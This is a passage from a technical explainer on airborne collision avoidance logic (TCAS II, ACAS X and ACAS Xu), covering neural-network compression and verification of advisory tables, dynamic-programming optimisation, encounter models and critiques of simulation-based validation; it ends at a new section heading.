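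Van Tooren and colleagues designed their search with cooperative traffic in mind. It first looks for a level path to the right of the intruder, then for a path above or below, and only then for one to the left. It also starts with the kinds of manoeuvre a human pilot would fly. The resulting path may be slightly longer than necessary, but the other pilot is more likely to expect it.

### How two aircraft avoid making the same choice

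Two identical controllers in a symmetrical encounter need some way to choose different manoeuvres. TCAS II does this without randomness by using transponder addresses to determine which aircraft chooses first, which Katz and colleagues call a leader-follower scheme. In principle, the two aircraft could share all their measurements and calculate the best pair of manoeuvres together, but this requires more communication and works poorly when the measurements are uncertain.

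ACAS X uses the same scheme, partly because it will operate alongside TCAS II for many years. When its aircraft is the follower, ACAS X adds a large penalty to every advisory that the leader has ruled out, and then chooses an advisory as usual.

Coordinating turns is more complicated than coordinating vertical maneuvers, in which the two aircraft should always go opposite ways. Aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but they should turn in opposite directions if one is overtaking. When their paths cross, the best combination depends on the details. ACAS Xu therefore carries a second table, which engineers compute in much the same way as the first. The leader looks up its own advisory in the first table and the message for the follower in the second. That message can be "do not turn left" or "do not turn right".

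The scheme relies on the intruder having compatible equipment and a crew that obeys it. At Überlingen the two systems had chosen opposite directions, but one crew flew opposite to its system's instruction. A hostile intruder could learn the leader's chosen direction from the message, so the coordination that protects two cooperating aircraft removes any benefit of choosing that direction at random.

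### Compressing the ACAS X table

Designers want a predictable controller for civil traffic. ACAS X already has one in its table, so a network only needs to reproduce the table's advisories in less memory.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) deals with the table of horizontal advisories from an early version of ACAS Xu. The table was originally hundreds of gigabytes, and engineers had already shrunk it by a factor of 180, mostly by dropping entries where the values change smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five scores each, one for "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre) and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. These 600 million numbers took up more than 2 GB, while the researchers thought older avionics could hold about 120 MB.

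Simpler methods did not compress the table well enough. A decision tree, which sorts situations through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, took up as much as 100 MB and still gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of situations. The network took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

The controller issues the advisory with the highest score, so even small errors in the scores can change its choice. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn 10.0 and a strong left turn 9.8. A network that scores them 9.8 and 9.9 is off by only 0.2 and 0.1, but it issues the strong turn instead of the weak one. Julian and colleagues therefore changed the training penalty so that it penalized the network more for scoring the best advisory too low, or any other advisory too high, than for errors in the opposite, harmless direction. The network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turning advisories with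 the ordinary penalty and 90–94% with the new one.

Up to a tenth of the network's turning advisories still differed from the table's, at least at that stage of the work. Even so, in millions of simulated encounters, the final network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. The researchers attribute the improvement to the network's smooth output, which removes some of the jumps between table entries.

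This result creates a problem for anyone who has to approve the network. If the table is the specification, every departure from it is an error, even one that makes the aircraft safer. If better simulation results are enough for approval, the table no longer defines the right answer, and the evidence depends on the simulated encounters instead. Most later work has used the table as the reference.

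### Reluplex: proving a property for every input

Testing a network at individual points can't show what it does in all the situations between them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program that can sometimes settle this by proof. (This is Guy Katz, not the Sydney Katz who led the survey of collision avoidance.) The team tried it on 45 networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype, each with 300 ReLU nodes. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

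A property has the form "for every input in region $X$, the output lies in region $Y$". One example is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Here $X$ is a range of distances, angles and speeds, and $Y$ contains all outputs in which some turn scores better than "clear of conflict".

The program looks for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$. If it finds one, engineers can study that specific situation. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for all the infinitely many inputs in $X$.

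Without the ReLUs this would be easy, because the weighted sums and the limits of $X$ are linear, and the standard simplex method can determine whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. A ReLU makes the problem harder because it follows one of two linear rules, depending on its input. When the input is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs the input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

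A toy network shows how splitting these cases gives a proof. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, its two hidden nodes compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and its output is their sum. Can the output exceed 1.5? Each node can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a limit of 2, which doesn't answer the question. Splitting does:

- If only the first node is active, $x$ is positive and the output is $x$, which is at most 1.
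- If only the second is active, $x$ is negative and the output is $-x$, which is also at most 1.
- If both are active or both inactive, $x$ must be 0 and so is the output.

No case allows 1.5, so the property holds. But two nodes produce four cases, and 300 nodes could produce $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one.

Reluplex avoids most of them by putting off the split. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to break the ReLU rule. The simplex search looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions. When a pair breaks the ReLU rule, the program corrects one of the two values and continues. It splits the node into an active and an inactive case, and tries each, only if these corrections fail. During the search it also calculates limits on each node's input, and a node whose input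 can only be positive needs no split. The problem remains NP-complete, so some properties may take too long to check even for a network of this size.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that the networks are robust around certain inputs, meaning that no change to the input below a certain size alters the advisory. The networks are therefore functionally deterministic around those inputs for any observer whose measurement error is below that size. No useful controller can be robust everywhere, because somewhere a small change in the input must switch the advisory from a left turn to a right turn.

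These proofs cover only the properties that someone specified. A network that never reports "clear of conflict" at close range could still advise a turn in the wrong direction. The proofs also concern the advisory at a single moment, so they don't show that an aircraft following a series of advisories will miss the intruder. And they assume the network computes with exact real numbers, while both the solver and the avionics round their results.

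### Safety Nets: a network plus its known errors

If the table is the specification, engineers can check the network against all of it. A Safety Net does this and then corrects every error it finds. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) published the most detailed study so far, by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on every entry in the table. Memorising the data is normally a fault in machine learning, but here it is the aim.
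2. Run every entry through the finished network and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each situation in which they differ, with the correct advisory, in a small table of exceptions.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry. If it is among the exceptions, use the stored advisory, and otherwise use the network's.

The combination agrees with the table at every entry, however bad the network is. A poor network only makes the table of exceptions longer.

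This was tested on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS issues turn advisories, and VCAS issues climb and descent advisories.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
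| Size of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

That leaves about 7,500 exceptions for HCAS and more than 800,000 for VCAS. When the study compared network designs, VCAS networks typically made far fewer errors than HCAS networks, the opposite of the final result. That comparison used medians, while the final figures are averages, so one or two bad networks among the nine could explain the difference.

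Computing an advisory on a workstation's CPU took 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, with spreads of 4 and 13 microseconds. ACAS X updates once a second, so both were fast enough and the variation would not affect the advisory, although avionics processors are slower.

The claimed memory saving is less convincing. The HCAS version is about nine times smaller than HCAS's own table, which has about 2.15 million entries with five scores each, or 41 MiB at four bytes per score. For VCAS, the reduction is less than sixfold. Christensen and colleagues instead compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS Xu would need. This makes the HCAS version look almost a thousand times smaller, but ACAS Xu covers far more situations than HCAS.

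A simple list of advisories, with one byte per entry and no scores, would be smaller still, at about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, and would give exactly the same answers as the Safety Net. The researchers estimate that tighter packing could shrink the VCAS version of the Safety Net to about 20 MiB, only about 15 MiB less than the simple list. Compression matters more for the full ACAS Xu table, where they estimate that each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion situations. They expect a Safety Net for that table to be considerably larger than theirs, but did not build one.

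Dropping the scores also discards information that ACAS X needs when the intruder's position is uncertain. ACAS X averages each advisory's scores over the possible positions, weighted by how likely each position is. Suppose two positions are equally likely. In the first, "climb" scores 10 and "descend" scores 0. In the second, "climb" scores 4 and "descend" scores 5. The averages are 7 for "climb" and 2.5 for "descend", so ACAS X would choose a climb. A system that stores only the best advisory for each position would have "climb" for the first and "descend" for the second, without the scores that show climbing is much better on average. The DLR networks learned only which advisory was best, so their guarantee applies when the intruder's position is known, and not to the weighted choice that ACAS X makes in flight.

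### Between the entries of the table

Aircraft positions almost never match a table entry exactly, so checking a network only at the entries would miss errors between them. For example, the network might correctly output "clear of conflict" at the entries for an intruder at 13,000 ft and 15,000 ft, but output a hard left turn at 14,000 ft.

The DLR study avoids the problem by rounding inputs so that the network never receives one between entries. Rounding makes the intruder's position less precise. HCAS divides the bearing into steps of 9°, so the rounded bearing can be wrong by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 11,000 ft away, this is a sideways error of about 860 ft, which is more than the 500 ft that defines an NMAC.

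The match with the specification depends on how the original system reads its table, and accounts of this differ. Julian and colleagues say that ACAS Xu used the nearest entry. A Safety Net that rounds the same way agrees with such a system everywhere. Sydney Katz and colleagues say that ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring entries, which can give a different advisory from the nearest entry alone. The DLR guarantee holds only at the entries themselves if the original system blends scores, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge.

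In an earlier study, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) made a stronger attempt to cover the situations between table entries. They divided the space of situations into boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, they compared the advisories the network could give anywhere inside with those the table gave. The box passed if the table allowed every advisory the network could give there. Otherwise, they stored the table's data for that box, and the controller used it instead of the network whenever the aircraft entered the box.

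A tool called DeepPoly checked the boxes first. It overestimates the range of possible outputs, so it can prove that a box passes but can't prove that one fails. Reluplex and a similar exact solver then checked the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided. DeepPoly took about a quarter of an hour for each network design, and the exact solvers took two days or more.

To make this feasible, the researchers fixed the ownship's speed at 438 ft per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only cases where the time until loss of vertical separation was zero. That gave 304,000 boxes, whereas varying the speeds would have given nearly 37 million. They argued that these speeds are usually the worst case, but the proof doesn't cover this assumption.

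The two designs they selected agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The DLR team reported that the stored exceptions took up only 162 and 39 kB, and the networks 122 and 218 MB. The network sizes seem far too large, because a network with six hidden layers of 50 nodes, like one of the designs tested, contains about 13,000 numbers and needs about 50 kB. Pagetti (2023), one of the study's researchers, gave the size of the networks that replace the 4 GB of tables as 3 MB.

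A box can pass even if it allows more than one advisory. In about 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, so the network must give the same one throughout. In the rest, the corners have different advisories. If one corner has weak left and another has strong left, the network may give either at any point inside, even right beside a corner that has the other. These boxes lie along the boundaries between advisories, where the choice of advisory is most sensitive to small errors.

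| | Rounding to entries (DLR, 2026) | Boxes (Damour and colleagues, 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The table's advisory at the nearest entry | An advisory that the table gives at some corner of the box |
| Inputs between entries | Rounded away | Covered by proof |
| Situations covered | All entries in two simplified tables | One vertical timing and one pair of speeds |
| Main cost | Errors from rounding | Days of computing |

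### The intruders behind the table

The case for this work is that regulators who have already accepted the table don't have to judge separately whether a neural network is safe, provided the network provably gives the same advisories. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) built a certification argument for ACAS Xu along these lines in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. It is a good argument, but a network that matches the table also inherits every assumption in it.

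The logic in version 7.0 of TCAS II sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when one crew disobeyed. A network trained to copy that logic perfectly would have failed in the same encounters. If a network had reversed the advisory correctly in one of them, it would have been counted as wrong, and a Safety Net would have overruled it.

Christensen and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be accurate in the real world because it was tested on every possible scenario. Those scenarios are the entries in a table, and in HCAS they all have both aircraft flying at 200 ft per second (about 118 knots). If an airliner approaches at 300 knots, the system still gives the advisory for an intruder at 118 knots, and this counts as fully correct. The study also assumes that every intruder broadcasts its position, which excludes gliders without transponders.

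Adding more speeds would fix the first of these problems, but a finer table would still depend on an assumption about what the intruder will do next. The ACAS X tables are based on the assumption that it accelerates at random around a straight course, with gentle changes more likely than violent ones. The network inherits this assumption from the scores, so comparing it with the tables cannot show whether real pilots fly that way.

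## The intruder as a random process

A computer calculates the ACAS X tables from a probability model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties for bad outcomes. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues proposed this method partly because TCAS II had accumulated rules that nobody could justify anymore. They expected safety committees to find a traffic model easier to check than the rules, since engineers can build it from recorded flights.

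### From a traffic model to a table

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version that issues only vertical advisories. They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends on the present one and the action taken, but not on anything earlier. A situation, or state, consists of:

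- the altitude difference between the aircraft, from −1,000 to 1,000 ft in steps of 100 ft
- the vertical speed of each aircraft, from −2,500 to 2,500 ft per minute in steps of 250
- the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally, from 0 to 40 seconds
- the advisory in force, if any, and the seconds left until the pilot responds, which together have 23 possible values

This gives 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23, or about 8.7 million states. The possible actions are to issue no advisory, or to tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute. Once an advisory is in force, the system can also strengthen it to 2,500 ft per minute, reverse it or end it.

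The transition model $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that state $s$ becomes $s'$ one second after action $a$. Each second, the model draws the intruder's vertical acceleration from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², about a tenth of gravity. These accelerations are independent, so an upward one doesn't make another more likely in the next second. The ownship moves in the same way until its pilot responds to an advisory. The pilot responds after exactly five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity, as TCAS II assumes.

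A new vertical speed usually falls between two grid values, so the model divides the probability between them. If a level intruder accelerates upwards at 3 ft/s² for one second, it is then climbing at 180 ft per minute. The model treats this as a 72% chance of 250 ft per minute and a 28% chance of zero, which keeps the average at 180.

The penalties $C(s, a)$ describe what the designers want to avoid:

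| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| New advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversed advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthened advisory | 0.009 |
| One second without an advisory | −0.0001 (a small reward) |

With these values, a new advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by at least about one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose the values somewhat arbitrarily and, in a later version, cut the penalty for an advisory to 0.001.

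The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming. Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected total penalty when $k$ seconds remain, where $s$ now stands for everything in the state except the time. At $k = 0$ it is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically, and otherwise 0. For every earlier second,

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \left[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \right]$$

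The sum is the average future penalty over all the states that could come next. Suppose that, from some state, climbing leads to an NMAC 2% of the time, descending 5%, and doing nothing 2.5%. Ignoring the smaller penalties, the totals are 0.03 for climbing, 0.06 for descending and 0.025 for doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore the best action, although climbing is slightly safer.

The computer repeats this for every state and second and stores the total for each action. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, note that the possible paths through such a model outnumber the particles in the universe. The calculation takes only about ten minutes on a desktop computer, because a single number for each state and action summarises all the paths that follow.

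Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* reports that the published standard for ACAS Xa defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages but omits the traffic model and penalties used to produce the table. Manufacturers receive the finished table and can use the standard to check that their units read it correctly, but not to find out what assumptions about intruders went into it.

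### Why the best policy sometimes waits

When an intruder is at almost the same height and still more than half a minute away, the best action in the table is often to issue no advisory, even if the aircraft are on a collision course. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the intruder will drift far enough up or down to need no advisory, a 20% chance that it will drift slightly up, and a 20% chance that it will drift slightly down.

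In this example, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a penalty of 1, and each advisory or reversal has a penalty of 0.01. If the system issues a "climb" advisory now, there is a 20% chance that the intruder drifts slightly up and the system has to reverse the advisory, which adds 0.01 and leaves, say, a 2% risk of an NMAC. The expected total penalty is 0.01 + 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.016. If the system waits, it needs an advisory only 40% of the time, and by then it can see which way the intruder is going. Even if the delay leaves a 0.5% risk of an NMAC in those cases, the expected total is 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.006. Waiting is the worse choice only when time is so short that the risk after a late advisory exceeds about 3%.

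The equation includes the benefit of deciding later with better information, because $J_{k-1}$ is calculated assuming that the system will make the best decision available one second later. TCAS II's calculation leaves out this benefit because it compares fixed paths.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos show the difference in a simulated head-on encounter with a climbing intruder. TCAS II issued a "climb" after four seconds, when the ownship was 324 ft above the intruder, and reversed it ten seconds later. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend too, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart vertically. The optimised logic waited until 15 seconds into the encounter and then issued a "descend", whose expected penalty was 0.012, against 0.013 for waiting longer and 0.020 for a climb. It strengthened the advisory eight seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart. A single illustrative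 encounter can't show which system is safer overall, and the 2010 report also includes another in which TCAS II prevented an NMAC and the optimised logic did not.

The table also contains no new advisories for the last five seconds before closest approach. The modelled pilot never responds in less than five seconds, so a later advisory would add a penalty without any benefit. Real pilots sometimes respond faster, and with a more realistic pilot model the system would keep issuing new advisories until later. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots depart from the fixed response the logic was optimised for. Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X now uses a random delay with a geometric distribution, in which a pilot who hasn't yet responded has the same chance of responding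 each second.

### Averaging over uncertain positions

In flight, the system doesn't know the state exactly, so it averages each action's penalty over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities $b(s)$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\, J(s,a)$$

This method is called QMDP. Acting only on the most likely state would be dangerous. Suppose the intruder has a 55% chance of being at a safe height and a 45% chance of being on a collision course. Doing nothing might have an expected penalty of 0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.135. If a climb has penalties of 0.01 and 0.05, its weighted average is only 0.028. QMDP chooses the climb, whereas a system that considered only the likelier height would do nothing.

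A known weakness of QMDP is that it assigns no value to gathering information, because the table is computed as if knowledge will be perfect from the next second onwards. For example, a turn would not score higher for bringing an intruder into a camera's view.

The time until closest approach is also uncertain, because either aircraft may turn. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use a second table that gives the probability that the aircraft will first come within 500 ft horizontally after one second, two seconds and so on. The system combines these probabilities with the vertical penalties. Keeping the two tables separate saves a great deal of memory, but it is correct only if vertical advisories don't affect horizontal movement. An intruder that saw the ownship climb and turned in response would break that assumption.

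The system also uses the motion model in flight to update $b(s)$ each second. It predicts where the intruder could have gone since the last measurement and compares that prediction with the new measurement. An inaccurate motion model can therefore distort both the penalties in the table and the estimate of the intruder's position.

### What the noise model leaves out

Independent accelerations tend to cancel each other out. An acceleration $a_i$ during second $i$ moves the intruder by $a_i(20 - i + \tfrac{1}{2})$ feet by the end of 20 seconds, so accelerations near the start matter most. Adding the variances gives the standard deviation of the altitude change:

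$$3\sqrt{19.5^2 + 18.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^2} = 3\sqrt{2665} \approx 155 \text{ ft}$$

An intruder that holds a steady upward acceleration of 3 ft/s² moves ½ × 3 × 20² = 600 ft in the same 20 seconds. This is nearly four standard deviations, and under the model the chance of a climb at least that large is about 1 in 18,000. Yet no single second looks unusual, because an upward acceleration of 3 ft/s² or more occurs in about one second in six.

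Few pilots would accelerate for that long. By the end, the intruder would be climbing at 3,600 ft per minute, well over the model's limit of 2,500. But an ordinary climb is also improbable in the model. A level intruder that accelerates at a quarter of gravity until it is climbing at 1,500 ft per minute, and then holds that rate, gains about 460 ft in 20 seconds, which is three standard deviations, or about 1 chance in 700. A pilot who has decided to climb keeps accelerating until the aircraft reaches the intended climb rate, whereas the model draws a new acceleration every second.

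Looking up the table again each second corrects much of this error. About three seconds into the ordinary climb, the system can measure the full 1,500 ft per minute, and its predictions are right on average from then on. Its predictions are worse if the intruder keeps accelerating. After five seconds at a steady 3 ft/s², the intruder is climbing at 900 ft per minute, and a projection at that speed underestimates its climb over the remaining 15 seconds by about 340 ft, or 3.4 of the model's standard deviations for that period.

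Designers can compensate by adding noise. With a standard deviation of 8 ft/s² for the accelerations, the altitude change after 20 seconds has a standard deviation of 413 ft, so a 600 ft change is no longer surprising. But the model then treats every steady airliner as equally erratic, which can lead to more unnecessary advisories. Designers can instead include the intruder's acceleration in the state, so that the model can represent a sustained manoeuvre. Even seven accelerations would increase the table from 8.7 million states to 61 million.

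### Encounter models

Simulated tests can use a far more detailed intruder than the table's simple one, because the test model never has to fit into an aircraft's memory. Engineers draw test encounters from an encounter model fitted to recorded traffic. Katz and colleagues describe the American models that preceded ACAS X. These models used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Engineers searched the tracks for encounters, extracted quantities such as speed and turn rate, and fitted a probability distribution to them.

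The distribution has to preserve the links between these quantities. Suppose 30% of aircraft fly high and 80% of those are fast, while only 10% of low aircraft are fast. Overall, 31% of aircraft are fast. A simulator that chose height and speed independently would make 22% of aircraft both low and fast, instead of the true 7%. A Bayesian network avoids this error by making the probabilities for each quantity depend on the values of the quantities that influence it.

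The American model for aircraft under air traffic control uses one network to choose the starting conditions from 16 variables, including airspace class and aircraft type. A second network then changes the turn rates and vertical speeds step by step. The model is correlated, meaning it generates both aircraft together, because a controller who sees a conflict may instruct both pilots. For aircraft flying visually without a controller, engineers use an uncorrelated model, drawing each track independently and then combining the two.

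Uncorrelated models exist for gliders, balloons, airships, helicopter ambulances and small drones, among others. Some rely on maps of infrastructure as well as radar. For new types such as air taxis, there may be too few flights to build a model from, so engineers have to use expert judgement. The resulting probabilities are opinions about how people will fly, though they may look as precise as those based on radar.

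Even nine months of radar data contain few close calls, partly because TCAS II prevents many of them. The models therefore have to extrapolate aircraft behavior in the most dangerous encounters from a much larger number of milder ones. The simulated intruders, like replayed recordings, don't react to the ownship unless they carry their own avoidance system.

### Estimating the risk of a rare event

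The simplest way to use an encounter model is Monte Carlo simulation: draw many encounters at random, simulate the controller in each one and count the NMACs. If the true probability of an NMAC per encounter is $p$ and the number of encounters is $n$, the estimate has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 NMACs. If $p$ is one in a billion, that takes about 100 billion encounters. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos needed about ten minutes of processor time per million encounters, and at that speed the test would occupy one processor for nearly two years.

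A test with no NMACs still gives an upper limit on $p$, their probability per encounter. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. By this rule of three, a million encounters without an NMAC give 95% confidence that $p$ is below 3 in a million.

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it simulates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur. Each NMAC then counts with a weight

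$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the encounter in the traffic model}}{\text{probability of the encounter in the test}}$$

Suppose violent manoeuvres occur in 1 encounter in 10,000 and cause an NMAC one time in five, while all other encounters are safe. The true NMAC rate is then 2 in 100,000, so an ordinary test of 10,000 encounters will probably find none. If half of the test encounters contain a violent manoeuvre, about 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters will end in an NMAC. Each of these NMACs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 1,000 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again 2 in 100,000.

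Choosing which encounters to favour is difficult. Katz and colleagues recommend the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, shifts the next batch towards encounters like those that went wrong, and repeats. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures, but doesn't aim to estimate their total probability.

For a simple enough traffic model, dynamic programming can replace the random runs. The computer works backwards as before, but follows the finished policy instead of choosing the best action, and adds up the probability of an NMAC instead of the penalties. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos obtained this probability for all 8.7 million states in eight seconds. Monte Carlo simulation would have taken about 17 years, even at one minute per state. They could also calculate the probability with a traffic model other than the one that produced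 the policy, to find the states in which an error in the model does the most harm.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, extended this calculation to neural networks loosely inspired by ACAS X. They divided the possible situations into cells, used a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give in each, and assumed it always gave the most dangerous one. The result is an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC. Unlike proofs about single advisories, it covers the whole encounter, but it still holds only for the traffic model they used.

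More runs and better sampling can't correct a traffic model that omits a kind of intruder. Suppose 1% of real encounters involve an intruder that the model leaves out, and these are 100 times as risky as the rest. If the risk of an ordinary encounter is $r$, the average risk is

$$0.99r + 0.01 \times 100r = 1.99r$$

The true risk is almost twice the estimate, and a billion simulated encounters would give the same wrong answer with more decimal places.

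Engineers could easily miss such a group. By the rule of three, if 300 recorded encounters include none of these intruders, their share of traffic could still be as high as 1%. More recordings would lower that limit, but only if the equipment can detect these intruders. Radar that relies on transponder replies, for example, will never record a glider without a transponder.

### Tests with the wrong traffic model

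Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first tested their optimised logic on intruders that followed exactly the motion model used to compute the table. In a million head-on encounters, the optimised logic allowed 3 NMACs and issued advisories in about 690,000 encounters, while TCAS II allowed 169 and issued them in about 994,000. Three NMACs are too few for a precise comparison, and the optimised logic could plausibly have been about 20 to 270 times safer than TCAS II. The test also strongly favoured the optimised logic, which was built for these intruders.

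They then deliberately tested the logic on intruders that didn't match its model. They optimised it for accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 ft/s² and tested it on intruders with standard deviations from 0 to 15 ft/s², running a million simulations at each level. Intruders more erratic than the logic assumed caused more NMACs, but it still performed much better than TCAS II at every level. When they instead varied the assumed noise and kept the intruders at 8 ft/s², assuming more noise produced more advisories and fewer NMACs.

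These tests changed only the size of the random accelerations, which were still independent from one second to the next. A harder test used the correlated encounter model based on radar data, in which aircraft turn and climb much more like real ones. The researchers also tried a more cautious calculation, called robust dynamic programming, which uses several transition models $T_i$ and assumes the worst one at each step:

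$$J_k(s) = \min_a \max_i \left[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T_i(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \right]$$

They used three models, with standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s². In the radar-based encounters the results were:

| Logic | Penalty for an advisory | NMACs per 1,000 encounters | Encounters with an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | none | 11.3 | 92.9% |
| Optimised for one noise level | 0.01 | 0.9 | 93.2% |
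| Optimised for the worst of three | 0.01 | 0.3 | 96.3% |
| Optimised for the worst of three | 0.1 | 2.9 | 83.1% |

This is good evidence that the method can work even when its model of intruder movement is wrong. The logic had about a thirteenth as many NMACs as TCAS II against intruders quite unlike those it was designed for, probably because it looked up a new advisory every second. The robust version cut NMACs by another two-thirds but issued more advisories. With the higher penalty, it issued about a tenth fewer advisories than TCAS II and had about a quarter as many NMACs, although the researchers describe that reduction as an order of magnitude.

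The 0.9 in the table is somewhat optimistic, because it is the best result from a range of assumed noise levels, and designers would not know in advance which level to choose. The tests also varied only how the aircraft moved. The logic still had perfect sensors and a pilot who responded after exactly five seconds, so the tests didn't include the disobedience and conflicting instructions that led to the Überlingen collision.

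### Tuning and testing with the same models

The finished ACAS X is the product of repeated tuning as well as optimisation. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months in which engineers simulated the system, adjusted its penalties and other settings, and simulated it again. Stroeve, of NLR, objects that this process can fit the system to the simulator's simplifications as well as to real traffic. If the approval tests share those simplifications, they can't reveal the problem. Developers of machine learning try to avoid the same mistake by keeping test data separate from training data.

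His main example is the treatment of altimeter errors. Engineers usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters and then add a random error to the final vertical separation. This ignores the possibility that an altimeter error during the encounter will change the advisory. In one of Stroeve's simulations, two aircraft with ACAS Xa were descending and only one crew obeyed its advisories. With perfect altimeters, the system reversed its first advisory to a climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 ft apart vertically. With small sensor errors, it sometimes told the crew to descend faster instead, which caused an NMAC. The usual method would have missed this NMAC because it would only have added a few dozen feet of error to the 1,376 ft separation.

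Stroeve compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters, in which both aircraft carried the same system and would have had an NMAC without it. The table shows how much the estimated probability of an NMAC rose when the altimeter errors acted during the encounter:

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
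| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The usual method therefore underestimated the risk in every set except the one with straight paths, where the risk was close to zero for both systems. Stroeve suggests that the larger errors for ACAS Xa may come from tuning it in simulations that used the shortcut. But the 63% could also reflect ACAS Xa's much lower risk than TCAS II in encounters with turns, which would make a similar absolute increase a larger percentage. One extra NMAC per 10,000 encounters adds 50% to a rate of 2 but only 5% to a rate of 20. Stroeve's explanation is stronger for encounters with changes of vertical speed, where sensor errors also added more risk to ACAS Xa in absolute terms.

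How pilots responded mattered more than sensor errors or the choice of system. In one simulated encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 ft apart vertically when both pilots responded normally, and 450 ft apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly, there was an NMAC, because each aircraft received a reversal just as the other changed direction. The usual validation combines runs in which both pilots respond normally with runs in which one doesn't respond, so it would miss this case.

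Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, do not answer Stroeve directly, but they point out that other organisations often evaluate a new system independently and that the standards committees discuss the results. Stroeve accepts that it is common practice to test a system on several encounter models. This guards against errors in any one model, as the different results for TCAS II in American and European traffic show. Independent evaluation doesn't fully answer his criticism, because separate organisations can share a method. He says the FAA's 2018 validation of ACAS Xa and EUROCONTROL's in 2022 both used the altimeter shortcut.

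Independent testing is harder still for uncrewed aircraft. Stroeve reports that the developers of ACAS Xu used encounter models of crewed aircraft because there were too few radar recordings of encounters with drones. A second team with the same recordings could build a different model, but it would still have to guess how drones behave in encounters.

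## The intruder as an opponent with physical limits

A designer who doesn't trust any probability model of intruders can check whether any intruder manoeuvre within stated limits could cause an NMAC. If none could, the likelihood of each manoeuvre doesn't matter. The limits can come from aircraft performance, which engineers usually know better than pilots' habits.

### Climbing away from the worst intruder

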